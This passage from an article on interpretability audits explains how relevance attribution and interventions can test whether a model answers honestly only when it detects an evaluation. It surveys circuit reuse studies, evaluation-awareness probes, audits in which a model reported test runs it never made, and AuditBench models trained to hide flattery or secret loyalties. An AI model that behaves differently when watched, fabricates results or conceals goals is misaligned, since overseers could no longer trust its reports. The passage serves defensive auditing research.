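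Attribution then divides the difference among the parts of the prompt. To check the scores, the auditor replaces each suspicious part with neutral text of similar length, such as a line about a software repository, and runs the model again. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the prompt | relevance | fall in score when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark line | 1.4 | 0.3 |
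| Company name | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both of these | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Record of the failed test | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Everything else | −0.7 | – |

The benchmark line's relevance of 1.4 makes it worth testing. Replacing it alone barely changes the score, because the company name still suggests a test. Replacing both the line and the name lowers the score from 3 to −0.6, making "Yes" the more likely answer. The honest answer depended on the two signs together. The auditor could not have learned this from the relevance scores or from single replacements.

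The auditor can use RelP to find the parts of the model involved, by ranking neurons by the estimated effect of replacing their activations with those from the neutral prompt. The auditor then replaces the activations of the highest-ranked neurons and checks whether the answer changes. As a control, the auditor does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

The analysis so far explains only one answer. To support a broader claim about the model's behaviour, the auditor should write down the hypothesis and test it on new prompts that vary both the task and the cues that the model is being tested. The test should measure how often the model answers honestly, not a logit. With 200 sampled answers in each condition and honesty rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 10 percentage points.

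*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, includes a test of this kind. The researchers reran one of their experiments with a note at the start of every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced bias in almost all the models and made them mention evaluation more often. This is causal evidence about an explicit note, but a model might react differently to a subtler sign, such as an implausible company name.

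### Do circuits carry over to other prompts?

The neurons behind an answer can differ from one prompt to the next, even within a simple task. Li and Subramani measured this variation for RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours and two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

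$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, the task's circuit is {A, B}. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so reuse, the average of these shares, is 56%.

Li and Subramani then set the task's circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 other prompts. They compared the result with the accuracy after removing a random set of units of the same size and type:

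$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of full model}}$$

The specificity gap is the comparison mentioned earlier: how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's, on average. The table shows median reuse and the averages of the other two measures over five models:

| | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
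|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but only a small fraction of their neurons recur. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

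RelP and EAP-IG performed about equally well on neurons, although their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16. For heads and MLPs, RelP's larger specificity gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was close to zero.

EAP-IG's much higher necessity for heads and MLPs is harder to interpret. On addition in Gemma 2 2B, its circuits contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks on average. Removing that many would disable almost any ability, and too few remain to build a control of the same type. The difference in necessity may therefore be due more to how many MLP blocks each method selects than to how accurate its scores are.

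The low reuse of neurons also needs careful interpretation. A 10% cutoff keeps 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per prompt, and many near the cutoff probably have small scores that vary by chance. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for verb agreement, but their sentences followed fixed templates. Li and Subramani tried cutoffs from 1% to 30%, and neurons always recurred far less than heads and MLPs.

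Even units that recur across prompts may not determine the model's answer. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, using EAP-IG. On the name task, removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed each prompt's own highest-scoring features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

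An auditor who collects neurons from many test-like prompts could make the same mistake by finding neurons that respond to the prompts' format. To support a broader claim, the auditor would have to show that the same neurons affect the answer on new prompts and that changing them has little effect on unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani studied small models and tasks with short answers, so it is unknown whether circuits are more or less consistent in larger models or in agents.

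### What the scores leave out

An auditor needs an output that shows a behaviour before attribution can help explain it, and finding one is often the hardest part of an audit. For example, if a model favours one government only when a user mentions a certain treaty, relevance scores on ordinary prompts will not reveal this.

Agents are also harder to audit because each attribution covers one prediction, and an agent may write thousands of tokens. Suppose the coding agent reads the benchmark line, writes in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial, and reports the failed test honestly 3,000 tokens later. That sentence of reasoning is now part of the model's input, so it may receive most of the relevance for the report, but the backward pass does not continue through the sampling step that produced it. The auditor needs a second attribution, starting from the sentence, to connect it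 to the benchmark line, and should test both links by intervention.

An input with low relevance may still have affected the answer. The company name in the example had a relevance of only 0.2, yet it was enough to keep the answer honest without the benchmark line. Under CP-LRP, a sign that affects the answer by redirecting attention could also receive little relevance.

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. The benchmark line might add 2.5 to the score by giving honesty more weight and subtract 2.4 by strengthening the model's tendency to report success. Its total relevance would then be only 0.1, although both effects are large. Scores for individual neurons may separate the two effects if the auditor keeps the neurons with negative relevance.

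An outside auditor of a closed model needs internal access from the developer and assurance that the model being examined is the one in use. The people who train a model can also make its explanations misleading while barely changing its behaviour.

### Which tool answers which question

Other tools address different parts of the audit question:

| Tool | Question | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
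| Relevance scores | What contributed to this output on this prompt? | The auditor must already have an output |
| Activation probe | Can a classifier recognise a test from the activations? | The model may not use that information |
| Learned features | Which learned concepts are active? | The relevant concept may have no feature |
| Jacobian lens | Which words is the model inclined to produce, now or later? | It covers mainly single-token concepts |
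| Behavioural test | Does the answer change when the sign changes? | The mechanism remains unknown |

Probes show that many models contain information about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear classifier can separate test prompts from others in all six open-weight models it examines, at least at some layers. This awareness appears only partly in the models' outputs, and changing the corresponding activations only partly controls it.

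*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy shows that information can be read from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. The choice of prompts also affects accuracy. One of the study's comparisons sets school mathematics problems against real conversations with chatbots, which a classifier could tell apart by subject alone.

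An auditor could start the backward pass from a probe's score instead of a logit, much as Achtibat and colleagues did to explain a linear film-review classifier on top of Llama 2. The relevance scores would show which words in the prompt led the probe to report a test. Intervening on the activations would then show whether the model's answer depends on that information.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the Jacobian lens during alignment tests, and that removing the corresponding representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. An auditor can therefore use the lens to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a possible test, without first choosing an output to explain.

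The intervention's effect has another possible explanation, though. Removing the representation of "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes can affect its later behaviour. The lens also does not identify which part of the prompt made the situation seem fake, but relevance scores could provide candidates.

### What audits used in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 audits relied heavily on tools that translate internal states into concepts or text. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to check whether the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. The investigator mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

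In one long simulated conversation, a user had become dependent on the model, which responded well. The conversation never mentioned grading, but several descriptions of the model's activations referred to it as a graded exercise. In another transcript, the model reported results from test runs it had never made, and the descriptions indicated that the results were invented. All the activations came from an early version of the model. The card's white-box section does not mention LRP.

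The closest match to LRP is in the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic monitored the model's activations during reinforcement learning and studied features associated with "transgressive action". Its tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic used gradient attributions to find causally important features. That description fits ordinary gradients as well as LRP's modified ones, so it does not show that Anthropic used LRP rules.

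Anthropic's audits also examined whether models recognise when they are being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested did not always appear in the text it generated. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

By November, the measurements were more specific. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a high score for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that a judge connected the internal readings to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

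Researchers could get that estimate by removing the signs of testing from the high-scoring transcripts, running the model again and counting how often its choice changes. Relevance scores might help them find signs that are not obvious.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on how much internal tools help an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

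With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to activations. Five tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easier group of models, but made little difference on models trained from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped very little on any group.

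None of the 13 configurations included LRP or another attribution method. LRP would be a poor first tool for this task because the investigator starts without a suspicious answer to analyze. A fairer test would add LRP after the investigator has found a suspicious answer, and measure whether LRP helps identify the trigger sooner.

### Cheap leads and false confidence

The main reason to use LRP anyway is that it saves compute. For a 1,000-token prompt, an auditor can run LRP and test the ten highest-scoring tokens with 12 passes through the model, while removing every token in turn would take about 1,000. Even if nine of the ten tokens turn out not to affect the answer, the auditor has wasted only nine passes and found one that does. *ADAG* shows the same advantage for neurons, where interventions exposed some of its labels as misleading.

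A tool can also be useful without being the best overall. In one AuditBench configuration, the investigator received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing agent. The investigator's overall success fell to 30.9%, but it recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. LRP might likewise find problems that other tools miss.

Leads that take little compute to produce can still distract an auditor or seem more conclusive than they are. For example, relevance scores that add up to a logit can make a doubtful explanation look complete. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced accurate evidence did not always help their investigator. Sometimes it hardly used the tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise or did not form the right hypothesis from the evidence. People have similar trouble with heatmaps.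 In the study of benchmark failures, the two researchers often disagreed at first about whether a heatmap or graph explained a failure.

Interventions catch false leads but miss causes that LRP ranked too low for anyone to test. An auditor can estimate how common these causes are by also testing a random sample of low-ranked passages. If none of 300 such passages changes the answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of low-ranked passages would do so on their own. A collection of 10,000 passages could still contain up to 100 missed causes, as well as passages that change the answer only in combination.

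LRP is therefore less risky for finding problems than for clearing a model. An auditor can use it to decide where to look and then confirm a problem with an intervention, but if LRP misses a cause, clearing the model can give false assurance. Low relevance on the benchmark line would not justify reporting that the line had no effect on the model's output.
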